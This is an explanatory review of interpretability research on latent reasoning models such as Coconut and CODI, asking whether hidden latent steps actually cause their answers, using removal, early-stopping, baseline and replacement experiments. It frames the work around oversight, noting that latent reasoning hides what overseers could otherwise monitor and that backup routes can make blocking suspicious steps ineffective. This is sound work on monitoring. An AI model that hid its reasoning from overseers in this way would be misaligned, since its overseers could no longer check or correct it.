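# How far latent reasoning steps cause a language model's answers, and why this differs between tasks

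## Latent reasoning steps and what it means for them to cause an answer

A latent reasoning model is a language model that does some of its intermediate computation in hidden vectors instead of written words. It takes latent steps between reading a question and writing an answer. Each latent step is one vector that the model computes and then feeds back to itself as input in place of a word. The main attraction is speed. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model took 0.17 seconds per arithmetic problem when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.062 seconds when it used latent steps.

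The drawback of latent reasoning is that people can't read it. Written reasoning is an unreliable record of how a model got to its answer, but overseers can still scan it for signs of harmful or misaligned behaviour. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that latent reasoning removes this option. Overseers who hope to monitor the vectors instead first need to know whether the answer depends on them, because if it doesn't, even a perfect translation of the vectors wouldn't explain the answer.

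Most of the evidence comes from models trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI. These models are small, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and are usually trained on one kind of problem at a time.

### The latent loop

An ordinary language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from the positions before it. The top layer's output at each position is called that position's last hidden state. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B. To produce the next token, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and feeds that token's embedding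 back in as the next input.

Explicit chain of thought uses this same loop for reasoning. The model writes "600 × 30 / 100 = 180" before it gives an answer, and everything it writes afterwards can draw on the 180. But each trip round the loop squeezes a vector of several hundred numbers down to a single token. The latent loop leaves out the squeeze and passes the vector itself back:

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad c_t = g(h_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

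Here $x$ is the question, $E(x)$ its embeddings, and $F_\theta$ the network. The subscript "last" marks the hidden state at the final position, and $c_t$ is the latent step, the vector fed back as input. The function $g$ may copy the hidden state or be a small trained network. After $T$ latent steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer with the question and all $T$ vectors still in its context.

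In most experiments $T$ is six, for easy and hard questions alike. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), who introduced Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, also tried a classifier that decided when to stop. It worked about as well as a fixed number of steps, so they kept the fixed number.

### How Coconut and CODI train it

A latent vector has no correct value that a trainer could write down in advance, so both methods start from problems with written solutions and train the vectors indirectly.

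Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought) introduces latent steps in stages. The model first learns to write full solutions. Stage $k$ then replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent steps. For example, if a solution has four written equations and $c = 2$, in the first stage the model reads the question, takes two latent steps, and must then write the second, third and fourth equations and the answer. In the second stage it takes four latent steps and starts writing at the third equation. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues ran three such stages and then one more, which kept the six latent steps and removed any remaining written steps. For logic puzzles they used $c = 1$ and six stages.

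The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is calculated only on the remaining text, so it doesn't directly constrain the vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains a latent step to help predict what comes next, not to compress the written step it replaced. They saw this as an advantage, since the model might find something better than the human-written step.

CODI trains one network in two roles at once, without stages. As the teacher, the network learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it takes six latent steps after the question and learns to produce only the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the teacher's error on its text, the student's error on the answer, and a matching term that links the two roles.

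The matching term measures the distance between the teacher's and student's hidden states, averaged over all layers, only at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins. Training reduces this distance by changing only the student's hidden states. The idea is that the teacher's state at the colon contains information from the written reasoning, so a student that reproduces the state has to get the same information from somewhere.

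When Shen and colleagues removed this term, the accuracy of their GPT-2 model on grade-school arithmetic fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a GPT-2 they had trained to answer without any reasoning. They also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's text, because that step states the final result and the teacher could copy it without carrying the rest of the reasoning in its hidden state. When they left that step in, accuracy dropped to 31.7%.

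Once trained, CODI and Coconut models run almost identically. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, the one difference is that CODI sends each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back, while Coconut feeds it back unchanged. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, class both methods as weakly supervised because neither ties each latent step to a particular piece of the written reasoning.

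### The questions that experimenters use

The same few datasets recur throughout this research, and the differences between them turn out to matter a great deal.

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school math word problems with 1,319 test questions. In one of them, John's grass grows half an inch a month, and he pays $100 to have it cut back to 2 inches each time it reaches 4. The question asks how much he pays per year, and the answer is $300. Because the answer can be any number, a guess is very unlikely to be right. For training, researchers mostly use GSM8K-Aug, an expanded set of about 385,000 problems generated with GPT-4, whose solutions contain only equations. In a sample problem, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The equations in the solution give 180, 60, 240 and then the answer, 360.

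PrOntoQA consists of true-or-false questions about made-up categories. One question has a jumbled list of facts, among them that Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, yumpuses are lorpuses, and lorpuses are floral. The model must judge whether the statement "Stella is not floral" is true or false, and the correct answer is false. The nonsense words keep the model from relying on what it knows about real animals or plants.

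Hao and colleagues built ProsQA as a harder variant of PrOntoQA, which has few misleading branches. Each question asks which of two categories an entity belongs to, so random guessing scores 50%. Their sample question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. It states that Tom is a terpus, terpuses are brimpuses and brimpuses are lempuses, along with about twenty other statements that lead elsewhere. The statements in each question form a directed graph, with an average of 23 nodes and 36 edges, in which a path runs from the entity to the right category but not to the wrong one. Hao and colleagues tried to keep the two families of nodes balanced in size, so that a model could not pick the answer from the shape of the list alone.

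CommonsenseQA differs from the other tasks in that a pretrained model may already know the answer before it takes any reasoning steps. It asks five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life. An invented example in the same style would ask where you would most likely keep a winter coat in July, with a closet, an oven, a river, a mailbox and a stage as the options. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained on a version that the makers of CODI had released with written reasoning attached, and tested on the original questions.

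### What the inventors took the steps to be doing

Hao and colleagues interpret Coconut's latent steps as a parallel search. On ProsQA, they cut the latent phase short, made the model continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle about Alex, the model after one latent step spread its probability over the four categories directly above him, with the highest, 0.33, on "lempus". After a second step it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on the branch through "grimpus" and can't be reached through "lempus" in one hop, so the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first step. Across the whole test set, the probabilities were also spread out after the first step and more concentrated after the second. They compared this pattern to breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores all branches of a graph level by level, and suggested that a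 single vector can hold several candidate paths at once.

Shen and colleagues originally interpreted CODI's latent vectors as something like a notepad for intermediate results. They converted each vector into words, as if the model were about to write its next word, and found such results. In one problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total through Wednesday. The vectors decoded to 24 and then 28, and the model correctly answered that he walked 13 miles on Wednesday. Among correctly answered problems, the top five decoded words matched the reference intermediate results 97.1% of the time when there was one result, 83.9% when there were two, and 75.0% when there were three.

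Both readings rest on what an observer can decode from the vectors, and later comparisons with control models have weakened both. Even if the decoding is sound, a latent vector can contain a number that the answer doesn't depend on.

### Two paths from question to answer

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes Coconut, a latent reasoning model, as the causal chain $x \to z \to y$, in which the question $x$ produces the latent steps $z$, and these produce the answer $y$. This chain leaves out any effect the question has on the answer without passing through $z$, so how far the latent steps cause the answer needs to be investigated.

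The causal graph also needs a direct path from the question to the answer that bypasses the latent steps, because the model attends to both the latent steps and the full question when it writes its answer. In Li and colleagues' equations, each latent step depends on the question and the earlier steps, and the answer is $Y = g(H_{1:T}, x)$, a function of all the latent steps *and* the question.

Written reasoning has the same two paths, and a trained model can rely mainly on either one. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested which causal links are active in existing chat models by corrupting their written reasoning and, separately, changing the instructions around the question. Putting wrong digits into GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning on GSM8K reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. On long additions, the same change reduced accuracy only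 from 78.2% to 76.4%, so the model's sums hardly depended on the digit-by-digit working it had written out. Bao and colleagues call this structure a common cause, meaning that the instruction causes both the reasoning and the answer, and neither causes the other.

A prompt can also affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a paper on written reasoning, splits the effect of a hint added to the prompt into these two parts. It reports a measurable effect through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

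Training does not specifically reward a latent reasoning model for using its latent steps. In Coconut's final stage, the loss depends only on whether the answer text is right, so a network that computes the answer directly from the question in its ordinary layers gets just as low a loss as one that uses all six latent steps. Researchers call this a shortcut. CODI's matching term adds some pressure to use the latent steps, but it applies at only one position, and the student could in principle reach the teacher's hidden state directly from the question.

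The original Coconut results give some indication of how well a model can answer without latent steps. Hao and colleagues trained one variant through the same stages as Coconut, removing written steps on the same schedule but adding no latent steps to replace them.

| GPT-2, training method | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
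| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages without latent steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, the dataset behind the search interpretation, a variant of Coconut with no latent steps scored within 1.5 points of the full model. On GSM8K it fell 12.5 points short. The ProsQA result shows that GPT-2 can learn to answer these puzzles by the direct path alone, so a score of 97% is not by itself evidence that the latent steps contribute. The full model may still use its latent steps on ProsQA, since the variant is a different network with different weights. The arithmetic gains are also smaller in larger models. Llama 3-8B scored 43.6% with Coconut, using one latent step per written step, and 42.2% when trained without reasoning.

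Blocking the answer's attention to the question does not by itself show that the latent steps compute the answer. *CASE* (2026) blocks this path for written reasoning and cautions that the reasoning positions have already attended to the instruction, so they may still carry a copy of it forward. A latent step could likewise pass on the raw question while the computation happens elsewhere.

### Necessity, sufficiency and influence

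The claim that latent steps cause an answer is a claim about what would happen if those steps were different. Testing it requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes the steps during a run and observes the output. In Li and colleagues' version, the experimenter overwrites the vector at one step and lets the model recompute all the later steps from it, so the measured effect includes any effects that pass through those later steps. "Cause" can then mean at least three things.

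Latent steps are *necessary* if the model fails without them. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a state or erasing its content. Almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy a little, so *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) requires, in its own tests of hidden states, that the ablation lower accuracy more than a comparable sham intervention does.

They are *sufficient* if they yield the right answer when the question's own information is corrupted. Here the experimenter copies latent steps from a clean run into a run on a damaged or different question, a form of activation patching, and sees whether the clean answer comes back. (Li and colleagues use the word differently. Their "sufficiency" asks how many latent steps the model needs before the correct answer can be decoded.)

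*Influence* is how much the output changes when an intervention changes a latent step, whether or not the model needs that step to answer. A common measure is the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes under the intervention. A finer measure is the shift in the model's output probabilities.

These sound like near-synonyms, and a toy example shows that they aren't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the point with logic gates; the version here uses pencils. In question A, a shop has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and 5 pencils are broken, so 24 − 5 = 19 are usable. In question B there are 7 boxes of 6 and 8 are broken, which leaves 42 − 8 = 34. Now imagine three models, all of which answer both questions correctly:

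- **Loud steps.** Both paths work out the whole answer. The latent steps cast three votes for their result and the direct path casts two.
- **Quiet steps.** The same, with two votes for the latent steps and three for the direct path.
- **Relay.** The latent steps supply only the total number of pencils, the direct path supplies only the number broken, and the model subtracts.

| Invented model | Question A, latent steps removed | Question B, latent steps from A | Question A, latent steps from B |
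|---|---|---|---|
| Loud steps | 19 | 19 | 34 |
| Quiet steps | 19 | 34 | 19 |
| Relay | no usable answer | 16 | 37 |

The first column of results tests necessity, and only Relay needs its latent steps. The second tests sufficiency, which means checking whether the steps from question A bring back 19 even though the model is now reading question B. Only Loud steps passes this test. In the last column, foreign latent steps change the answers of both Loud steps and Relay, so the steps influence the answer in both models, even though Loud steps can do without them.

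In Quiet steps, the correct answer's lead shrinks from five votes to one, but the flip rate is zero, so an experimenter who looked only at final answers would wrongly conclude that the latent steps do nothing. On a harder question, where the direct path favored one answer less strongly, the same steps might decide the outcome. The sufficiency result also depends on how the experimenter removes the original question. Quiet steps fails the test when question B is substituted, but passes when the question is blanked out, because the two votes for 19 are then the only votes.

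The Loud steps case causes the most trouble in practice. Its latent steps carry the majority in every normal run, but removing them changes no answers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same thing in real networks, where normally idle backup components start doing a job when an experimenter disables the component that usually does it. In the work they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Aswal and colleagues expect something similar in latent reasoning models, because a language model often has several circuits that compute the same answer. They therefore object to sorting latent steps into "used" and "not used" based on a removal test, and instead measure how strongly the steps affect the output while present.

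## Removing latent steps to test whether they are needed

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its latent steps is to remove some and see whether the answer changes. Normally, an end-of-thought marker ends the latent phase after six steps, and the model then writes its answer. An experimenter can force the model to answer with fewer steps by inserting the marker earlier, or with none by inserting it right after the question.

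### Stopping early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped Coconut and CODI models at every point from zero steps to five and compared each answer with the one the same model gave after all six. In one problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres, so he gets 55 litres a day. The model's answer depended on where they stopped it:

| Latent steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
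|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 85 | 85 | 55 | 165 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The final answer first appears after two steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call this the *first match*. A third step then turns the answer into 165, and 55 only stays in place from the fourth step on, so the *stable match* is four. If $a_\ell$ is the answer after $\ell$ steps, the two measures are:

$$\text{first match} = \min\{\ell : a_\ell = a_6\}, \qquad \text{stable match} = \min\{\ell : a_m = a_6 \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}$$

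These are 33% and 67% of the six available steps. The stable match is the more reliable measure because a first match can happen by chance, especially on ProsQA, which has only two answer choices. Both measures compare answers with the model's own six-step answer, even when that answer is wrong, so they show how soon the model settles on an answer, which may be before or after it finds the right one.

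For comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same test on models with explicit chain of thought, removing whole written steps. The table gives the average stable match they found, as a percentage of the full reasoning.

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
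| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On arithmetic, the GPT-2 models' answers stop changing after about four latent steps with Coconut and three with CODI. The models first give their final answer slightly earlier, after 54.4% and 44.2% of the steps, respectively. On the two logic tasks, the latent models almost always give their final answer with no latent steps, while the models that reason in writing need between half and nearly all of their steps.

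Individual arithmetic problems vary widely around the averages. The standard deviation is between 32 and 36 percentage points, or about two steps, so the answers to some problems settle immediately and others only at the end. The Llama version of Coconut needs little more than one step on average. It also has little accuracy to lose when steps are removed, since its 35.7% is not far above the 30.1% of a Llama trained to answer directly.

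Comparing only final answers would miss latent steps that make the model more confident without changing its choice, like those of the invented Quiet steps model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer as they allowed more steps. This probability rose on arithmetic, but on the logic tasks it averaged close to 1 at every number of steps, including zero, and the rest of the output distribution hardly changed either. This makes it less likely that the latent steps make a large hidden contribution on the logic tasks, although a probability already near 1 has little room to rise.

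These results count against the idea that Coconut needs a step-by-step latent search to solve ProsQA, but they don't rule out that it searches in some other way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the model could search while reading the question, or during the latent steps when it runs all of them.

### When the correct answer first appears

Li and colleagues also stopped models early, but looked for the *correct* answer instead of the model's eventual one. For each question $i$ they recorded $k_i$, the smallest number of latent steps after which the model answers correctly, and then plotted the share of questions solved by step $k$:

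$$S(k) = \frac{\#\{i : k_i \le k\}}{N}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 6$$

The numerator is the number of questions whose $k_i$ is at most $k$, and $N$ is the total number of questions. These curves cover Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B.

On CommonsenseQA, the curves typically rise quickly over the first few steps and then flatten. On GSM8K they often keep rising, in several cases right up to the sixth step. The stronger base models solve more questions after a single step and flatten sooner. The training method matters less, as the Coconut curves don't consistently resemble one another, and neither do the CODI curves. (Cui and colleagues also varied the number of steps, to compare methods with weaker and stronger supervision.)

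Because $S(k)$ is cumulative, Baldur's problem would count as solved from step two onwards, even though the model gets it wrong at step three. The $S(k)$ curve can therefore never fall, and its value at step six can be higher than the model's real accuracy.

On multiple-choice questions, the curve can rise just because the model's answer changes between stops. A model that made a new random guess at each of the six stops would pick the right one of five options at least once on $1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$ of questions. Correct guesses are much rarer when the answer can be any number, so the late rise on GSM8K is better evidence that the later steps contribute something.

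The curves also start at one step rather than zero, so the early plateau on CommonsenseQA can't show whether the model needed that first step. Later steps may still be useful even if the model can answer correctly early on. Li and colleagues distinguish between an answer becoming available and becoming stable, and suggest that later steps may consolidate the answer.

### Removing every step

Aswal and colleagues skipped the latent phase entirely and measured how accuracy changed. Besides ordinary Coconut and CODI models, they tested two variants of Coconut that serve as controls:

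- **Pause tokens.** This variant goes through the same training stages, but its six extra inputs are fixed, learned vectors. The model can compute at those positions, but it doesn't feed its hidden state back in as the next input.
- **Mixed stages.** This variant keeps the latent loop but disturbs the training schedule. With probability 0.3, it trains on another stage instead of the scheduled one.

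The results for GPT-2 were:

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA, steps present | ProsQA, steps removed | GSM8K, steps present | GSM8K, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

When its latent steps are removed, Coconut gets one fewer of the 500 ProsQA questions right, but on arithmetic it loses more than three quarters of its correct answers. CODI loses nothing on ProsQA and 16.2 points on arithmetic. In the Llama-3.2-1B versions, Coconut falls from 33.2% to 12.1% on arithmetic and CODI from 44.6% to 23.5%, while neither changes on ProsQA.

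Only the mixed-stages model gets better at arithmetic without its latent steps. Coconut's training schedule starts with fully written solutions. If the model kept training on these in later stages, it may have learned to write out its reasoning whenever it gets no latent steps. That would explain why its score without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 with written reasoning. Similarly, the Llama version scores 49.4% without latent steps, against 53.3% for a Llama that reasons in writing. If so, written reasoning replaced the latent steps when they were removed, and the improvement doesn't show that the latent steps were harmful.

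Removing Coconut's latent steps lowers its arithmetic accuracy by 28 points, to 7.7%. Part of this drop may occur because Coconut, a version of GPT-2, was never trained to answer without them. GPT-2 scores roughly 17% when it is trained to answer directly.

Removing the pause tokens from the Llama pause-token model cuts its arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, although those tokens never carried a result from one step to the next. A drop after removal therefore shows only that the model depends on something at those positions, which might be a chain of intermediate results, extra room for computation, or just the input format it was trained on.

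Removal also lowers accuracy in some larger models. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) applies a different training method to models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Ignoring the latent tokens at test time lowered average accuracy by 9.1 points in the smaller model and 6.5 in the larger one. Models trained with plain pause tokens from the start scored 11.3 and 7.2 points lower. The two losses are roughly similar at each size, so an unfamiliar format probably explains less of the loss from removal than it does in the small Coconut models.

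### Choosing a fair baseline

Shen and colleagues compared CODI with a separate model that they had trained only on questions and answers, rather than with a version of CODI whose latent steps had been removed. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 24.7 points higher on GSM8K. But CODI was also trained on worked solutions, so some or all of the difference could come from what it learned from them rather than from its use of latent steps at test time.

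Training length can also differ. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, the GPT-2 Coconut models trained for 50 passes over the data and the answer-only models for 25.

A fairer comparison uses a single model that can answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps. Markers in the input select the mode. In direct mode, the marker that closes the reasoning comes immediately after the question. Because all three modes share weights and training data, the gap between the latent and direct modes measures what the latent steps add at test time.

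An early model of this kind was a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B, trained on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA together. Its scores below include MultiArith and SVAMP, two more sets of arithmetic word problems that it was not trained on.

| Test set | Direct | Written | Latent | Gain from latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.72% | 42.10% | 41.60% | +4.88 |
| MultiArith | 67.78% | 80.37% | 83.33% | +15.55 |
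| SVAMP | 45.77% | 48.50% | 48.50% | +2.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.19% | 64.78% | 66.94% | −0.25 |

On GSM8K, the fairer baseline reduces the apparent gain from 24.7 points to about 5. The gain is much larger on MultiArith, but there is none on CommonsenseQA, where written reasoning makes the model slightly worse.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe adopted this design and extended it to Coconut, GPT-2 and the logic tasks. Their results can be compared with both baselines. Each number below is the accuracy gain from using latent steps, in percentage points.

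| Model | GSM8K-Aug, against a separate answer-only model | GSM8K-Aug, against the same model's direct mode | ProsQA, against a separate answer-only model | ProsQA, against the same model's direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | +16.3 | −0.3 | +22.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +25.4 | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +5.6 | +0.9 | +9.8 | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | +25.9 | −2.4 | +11.2 | −0.4 |

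On ProsQA, the three-mode Coconut model based on GPT-2 scores 94.2% both with and without latent steps, while a GPT-2 trained only on answers scores 76.0%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the improvement over answer-only models on the logic tasks probably comes from the training and not from extra computation at test time.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Only the GPT-2 version of CODI gains much from its latent steps. The Llama version scores 36.1% in direct mode and 33.7% in latent mode, a loss of 2.4 points. The earlier model, with the same base model and method, rose from 36.7% to 41.6%, a gain of 4.88 points. The direct scores are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from the latent modes. A gain of a few points evidently depends on the details of training.

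The three-mode design also has a drawback, because learning to answer directly seems to make the latent mode worse. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's ordinary CODI model based on Llama scored 56.0% on GSM8K-Aug, but the latent mode of its three-mode counterpart scored 33.7%. For Coconut on GPT-2, the corresponding scores were 33.1% and 22.1%. A network trained extensively to answer directly may keep doing so even when it has latent steps available. If so, the fair baseline would understate how much an ordinary latent reasoning model gains from its steps.

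This may be why the two tests seem to give conflicting results on arithmetic. In Aswal and colleagues' experiment, CODI on Llama loses 21 points when they remove its latent steps, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode model does slightly better without them. The removal test measures how well a network performs without steps it has always had, whereas the three-mode test measures what the steps add once the network has also learned to answer without them. A model can therefore depend heavily on its latent steps even if different training would have made them unnecessary.

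### Backup routes

Removing the latent steps changes nothing on ProsQA. The model may still depend on the steps when they are present, but have a backup route that produces the same answer when they are gone, as the invented Loud steps model does. Aswal and colleagues point out that earlier removal tests can't distinguish a model that is unable to use its latent steps from one that finds another way to the answer when they are removed.

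*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, an ordinary language model. When experimenters removed one attention layer, another had a larger effect, which made up for part of the loss. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the earlier suggestion that models learn to compensate from dropout can't be the general explanation. The finding also makes it unclear whether to attribute an answer to the layer that has the effect in a normal run or the one that compensates when that layer is missing.

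Nothing actually has to switch on for removal to give a misleading result. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting those neurons, they varied the strength of their signal and measured how the contribution of later components changed. For most of these components it followed a straight line:

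$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal is reversed. "Own" is what the later component contributes independently of the neuron, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly it responds to the neuron. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma$. They call these 52 counterweights, because they oppose the neuron's signal even in a normal run.

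As an example with invented numbers, suppose a neuron adds 10 points to the correct answer's lead, and a later counterweight has an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −3. In a normal run the counterweight contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the lead is 8. When an experimenter removes the neuron's signal, the counterweight contributes 1, so the lead is 1. The lead has fallen by only 7 points, although the neuron was supplying 10. This looks as if the network repaired itself, but the counterweight followed the same rule in both runs.

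Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons in ordinary language models, so their numbers don't carry over to latent steps. But if latent reasoning models also contain components that offset one another, removing steps could underestimate their contribution, even in a model with no backup route.

If the answer stays the same without the latent steps, a user could skip them on that task to save time. However, an overseer may achieve little by blocking or correcting a suspicious latent step if the model can reach the same answer without it. To find out whether the steps affect the answer when they are present, an experimenter has to keep all six and change what they contain.

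## Replacing latent steps and choosing the replacement

Replacing a latent step means overwriting its vector while keeping its place in the sequence. The model still takes six latent steps in the format it learned during training, so a missing position can't explain a changed answer. But the experimenter has to choose a replacement vector, and the same model can seem to depend heavily on its latent steps with one choice and hardly at all with another.

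### Overwriting a step and recomputing the rest

Li and colleagues describe the procedure as a *do-intervention*, a term from causal inference for setting a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes determine it. If the experimenter overwrites step $t$ with a vector $r$, the latent steps become:

$$\tilde c_s = \begin{cases} c_s & \text{for } s < t \\ r & \text{for } s = t \\ g\big(F_\theta(E(x), \tilde c_1, \dots, \tilde c_{s-1})_{\text{last}}\big) & \text{for } s > t \end{cases}$$

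For example, if an experimenter overwrites step three, the first two steps stay the same, and the model computes new vectors for steps four to six before writing its answer. An experimenter can also overwrite all six steps, in which case the model recomputes only the answer.

Even when all six vectors are overwritten, the layers at each latent position still attend to the question, and the answer can use what they compute there. The latent steps then work much like the pause tokens in Aswal and colleagues' control model. Replacement therefore tests whether the answer depends on the vectors' contents, whereas removal takes away both the contents and the extra computation.

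The model has more chances to recover when only one latent step is overwritten than when all six are. The earlier steps still hold their results, and the later ones may use the question to recompute what was lost. A model can therefore have a low flip rate when each step is overwritten alone and still depend heavily on the six steps together.

### Counting changed answers

The flip rate counts every answer that changes. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, combine it with a second measure, the *preserved-when-correct rate*, which covers only the questions that the model normally gets right. If $a_i$ is the normal answer to question $i$, $\tilde a_i$ the answer under the intervention, and $y_i$ the correct answer, then:

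$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{i : \tilde a_i \neq a_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{preserved when correct} = \frac{\#\{i : \tilde a_i = a_i = y_i\}}{\#\{i : a_i = y_i\}}$$

Here is an invented example with ten questions:

| Normal answer | Answer after replacement | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 1 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 2 |

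Three of the ten answers change, so the flip rate is 30%. The model keeps five of its six right answers, so the preserved-when-correct rate is 83%. One correction cancels out one new error, so accuracy stays at 60% and comparing accuracies alone would miss all three changes.

Replacing latent steps can also correct wrong answers in real models. Jin and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on a version of GSM8K with two answer options. When they replaced all its latent steps with zeros, 91.9% of its right answers stayed right and 18.0% of its wrong answers became right, so the original latent steps had sometimes caused it to choose the wrong option.

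The fourth row of the table matters when comparing tasks because a wrong answer to a two-option question can only change into the right one, while a wrong answer on GSM8K can change into any other number. Small models get most GSM8K questions wrong, so some flips on open-ended arithmetic may be unstable wrong answers changing into other wrong answers.

### What to put in place of the vector

Zeros are the simplest choice because they need no data and give the same result every time. They erase everything in the vector, including what all latent steps have in common, such as the vector's usual size. *The Hydra Effect* warns that zeros are typically outside the range of inputs used in a network's training, unless that training included randomly switching off layers. The answer may therefore change only because the model can't handle an all-zero input.

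Replacing a vector with its average at that position over many questions keeps what the questions have in common and erases what distinguishes them. This tests whether the answer depends on information specific to the question. But the average can be a vector that no real question produces. For example, if the vector points one way when a question needs addition and the opposite way when it needs subtraction, the average points neither way.

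Random noise of the same length as the original vector keeps the input from being too small or too large. It also contains almost nothing of the original, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given vector (the cosine of the angle is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$). However, the model may never have seen a vector in that direction. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also matches the noise to the mean and standard deviation of the real latent vectors. The paper tested Monet, a model that reasons about images, and found that its answers on three visual benchmarks barely changed when this noise completely replaced its latent steps.

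The last option is to take the steps from another question. The model really produces each of these vectors, but during training it never saw John's lawn together with latent steps about Walt's walks. The steps also contain information about the wrong problem. If the answer changes, the model may have lost something it needed, or the foreign steps may have pushed it towards another answer, as they do in the invented Loud steps model. As *The Hydra Effect* points out, averaging the *effects* of vectors from many randomly chosen questions is also different from measuring the effect of one averaged vector.

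An experiment can still be valid when the replacement vector is unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones. Suppose the replacement is $h + v$, where $v$ is the unnatural part, and the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so $v$ is harmless because it doesn't change the layer's output. A departure is pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The result then shows how the network reacts to a strange input, which may have little to do with how it normally reaches an answer.

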